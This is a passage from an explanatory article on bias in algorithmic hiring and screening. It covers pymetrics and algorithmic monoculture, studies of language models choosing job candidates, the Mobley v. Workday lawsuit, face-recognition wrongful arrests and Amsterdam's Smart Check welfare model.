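The researchers also had no independent measure of who would have done the job well, so they can't compare true positive rates. Adverse impact is enough to start an investigation in the United States but doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The models are at least four years old, and software that reads CVs may behave differently from software that scores games.

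The study can't establish Stanford HAI's claim that the tools increase racial bias, because it has no record of whom the same employers would have chosen without pymetrics. The nearest human comparison is an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the rate at which employers made contact by 2.1 percentage points, from about 25%. That is a relative gap of about 8%, close to the 10% gap in the pooled pymetrics data. But the comparison doesn't show whether human or algorithmic screening is fairer, because the invented applicants were equally qualified by design and pymetrics' real applicants may not have been.

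### People whom every model rejects

If a person rejected by one employer applies to another and both use pymetrics, the second assessment partly repeats the first. The company keeps an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so models that give those results similar weight will produce similar scores. Bommasani and colleagues also found 42 models that more than one employer used, and in those cases the second score is a copy of the first.

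This is algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. To see whether it made a difference, the researchers counted people whom pymetrics recommended for none of the positions they applied to. Among people who applied to exactly ten positions, the share was 4%. Only 522 people did so, which makes the 4% about 21 people. The result for four applications rests on far more data. Of 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been roughly

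0.418⁴ = 3%.

The researchers' own baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed rates were significantly higher than that too.

Any sensible screening would produce some excess over the baseline, because a person poorly suited to office work will probably fail at several employers that judge applicants accurately and separately. Without a measure of quality, the study can't divide the excess into deserved rejections and shared mistakes.

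Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with the experiment that used invented applications. In that experiment, applicants with the same name and characteristics heard back from no employer about as often as they would if employers decided independently. But Kline and colleagues had made all the applications about equally appealing, so employers' decisions would look independent even if their tastes were similar. The contrast is therefore weak evidence that human recruiters, judging real people, would spread rejections more evenly.

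A simulation provides better evidence that the rejected applicants were not hopeless candidates. The researchers asked pymetrics to run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, including models for jobs they had never applied to. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people apply to only some jobs, so the researchers also limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones they had really applied to. Under that limit, it took 25 applications to bring the share of applicants with no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

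In the data, 84% of people applied to only one pymetrics position, so most of them could not have been screened by the same software twice. It is unknown how often they were screened by similar software from other companies.

### Whether a shared algorithm leaves more people without work

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan say they think critics exaggerate the danger. They point out that the number of people without a job depends on how many jobs there are. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people miss out whether or not the firms share an algorithm. The first firm's second choice may get the job at the next firm, because the top candidate has already been hired.

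They illustrate this with three candidates and two firms that hire in turn. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible orders, and candidate C comes last and misses out in two of them. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs, and C misses out in 12, so the chance is one in three either way. A shared algorithm doesn't clearly put entire groups at more risk either. It will shut out a group that it ranks at the bottom, but separate algorithms can also leave a group jobless even if none of them ranks it last.

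Creel, who worked on the pymetrics study, argues elsewhere that what matters is whether a person's application ever reaches a human. Hedden and Raghavan reply that getting past the first screen does little for someone who doesn't get the job.

Their argument is convincing about the number of people excluded in one round of hiring, but less informative about how exclusion builds up for one person. Suppose the 100 candidates compete again every year. With one fixed ranking, the same ten people are jobless every year. If ten people were chosen at random each year to miss out, a given person's chance of missing out five years in a row would be one in 100,000. Separate algorithms would produce a result somewhere between these extremes, since they would rank some candidates similarly. Long unemployment damages people's finances, health and later chances of work, so ten people out of work for five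 years may be worse off in total than fifty people out of work for one.

Hedden and Raghavan also discuss the case of Kyle Behm, which the writer Cathy O'Neil described. One firm after another rejected Behm, and he eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. Other applicants got those jobs, but that doesn't help a person whom every firm rejects.

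Hedden and Raghavan find another objection more persuasive. A shared algorithm tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate over those about whom there is more uncertainty, so employers as a whole explore less. The same mechanism sorted identical groups into different jobs in the hiring game. Combining several algorithms into one could solve the problem, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure that this is practical.

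### Language models as recruiters

Employers increasingly use large language models to read applications, and many of these models are trained on similar data with similar methods. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested whether models from ten developers reject the same people. They gave each model a job vacancy and two invented candidates and asked which one to interview. One candidate's name and graduation year varied to suggest a Black or white person, a man or a woman, and someone under 35 or over 45. The test covered 76 occupations, and each model made 121,600 choices.

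The researchers counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other candidate most of the time. If each model picked a favourite at random, about 1% of candidates would meet this definition. If all ten always agreed, about half would, because one of every two candidates has to lose.

They ran the test on two versions of each model. The base version has learned only to continue text, while the post-trained version has also learned to follow instructions and give useful answers.

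| | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Systemically excluded, all candidates | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least excluded demographic group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most excluded demographic group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

Most of the overall rise reflects qualifications rather than bias. Post-trained models gave more weight to how well a candidate's skills and experience matched the vacancy, so they more often preferred the same candidates. Qualifications can't explain the differences between groups, because the researchers gave every group the same profiles. Among post-trained models, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. Every post-trained model chose older candidates less often, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. The models tended to favour Black and female candidates.

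Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training makes inequality worse. The gap between the most and least excluded groups did grow, from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the most excluded group went from almost three times the least excluded group's rate to less than twice. The shift against older candidates is better evidence of a new bias, because it appeared in eight of the ten models. In one model whose intermediate versions the researchers could examine, most of that shift came from the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

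*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) found much less bias in the one model it tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers work for Malt, a company that matches freelancers with clients. They had the model score 172,800 pairings of invented freelance software developers with projects in France. Skills, experience and reputation largely determined the scores, while names that suggested a woman or an Arab man made very little difference on average.

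The same study found that the model weighted qualifications differently depending on the group. Average scores can hide how this affects a shortlist. Suppose half the men and half the women are experienced. Experienced men score 8 and inexperienced men 6, while experienced women score 7.5 and inexperienced women 6.5. Both groups average 7, but a client who interviews only people scoring at least 8 will see no women.

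The two studies don't contradict each other. Hoffmann and colleagues did not vary age, where Bone and colleagues found the most consistent bias, and they tested only one model, so they couldn't check whether different models share errors. Both studies used invented profiles, and neither tested the strongest models now available. Their results show what could happen to applicants, but not how many people it has happened to.

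The group a model favours also depends on the task. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five older models estimated salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in 12 versions with the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences between racial groups were less consistent. Names and pronouns explained only part of the gap between men and women. The rest came from words the researchers had used to describe the candidates, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. So the same kind of software may select women for interview more often but suggest lower salaries for them.

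Discrimination by human recruiters has been documented for longer and more consistently. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries, which found widespread racial and ethnic discrimination that had changed little over time. Another review found that discrimination against older candidates was at least as severe. An employer who replaces recruiters with a language model might therefore reduce one human prejudice and keep another. There is also a risk that many employers would then share whatever bias remains, whereas human discrimination varies a great deal between companies.

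### The lawsuit against Workday

A case in California may settle who is responsible when shared hiring software disadvantages a group. Workday sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's tools and that every employer rejected him, in some cases within hours (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

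The plaintiffs claim that Workday's AI learns from employers' existing workforces, as the pymetrics models did, and can reproduce their biases. Workday disputes this. The judge rejected the claim that the company meant to discriminate, but let the case continue on disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group.

In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim together. The law firm DWT (2025) explains that the standard for this step is low and that the court examines the evidence much more closely later. More than 15,000 people have joined. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in the summer of 2026 the judge kept claims under California law in the case and refused the company an immediate appeal on the age claims.

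On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked the judge to break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that its customers make the decisions, that different customers switch on and configure different features, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet ruled on whether the software discriminated.

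Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that did not. Rejections alone don't prove bias, because more than nine in ten applications fail anyway, based on the plaintiffs' own 2024 figures of 356 million applications and 27 million offers. But that high failure rate also means the comparison can't show that the software is unbiased. If a feature cut older applicants' chance of an offer from 8% to 5%, nearly all of them would still report rejection from both kinds of employer. A useful test would compare rates for each position, as in the pymetrics study. Bot Mutiny reports Workday's argument that the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data that Workday and others handed over don't include it.

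### Wrongful suspicion

Rejected applicants rarely learn that software made a mistake. Wrongful arrests are much more visible, so the evidence consists of individual cases rather than rates. At least nine wrongful arrests in the United States involve face recognition.

In one case, the New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a woman reported that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. In August, The New York Times reported that Williams was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she described, and that his phone placed him miles away. He spent more than two days in custody before prosecutors dropped the case. Detroit police had arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and prosecutors dropped that case too.

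Both are Black, and Black people, especially women, had high false positive rates in several of the face recognition tests. That makes it plausible that such arrests affect Black people disproportionately, but nine cases can't establish a rate. Nobody has published how many searches were run, and the count misses people who plead guilty or never learn about the search.

In both cases, a witness also contributed to the error by picking the suspect from a set of photographs after the software had suggested that person. The witness's choice is weaker confirmation than it looks, because a search for similar faces is likely to find an innocent person who resembles the offender. Witnesses also make mistakes without software, and no study compares the rate of wrongful arrests with and without face recognition.

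Welfare checks can put more people under wrongful suspicion, as happened in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer system, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described the attempt in June 2025. The model learned from past investigations, so its labels covered only people who had been investigated. Although it did not use nationality or sex, its first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants.

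The developers reweighted the training data, and the gap between these groups largely closed in tests. In 2023, the city tried the corrected model on new applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The pilot did not show that the model was better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and Amsterdam abandoned the model.

A short pilot produces few wrong flags for each group, so chance may explain part of the reversal. Differences between the new applicants and the people the city had investigated before may also have contributed. Because the city tested the model on live applications and checked the errors by group, it found the problem before using the system on all its applicants.
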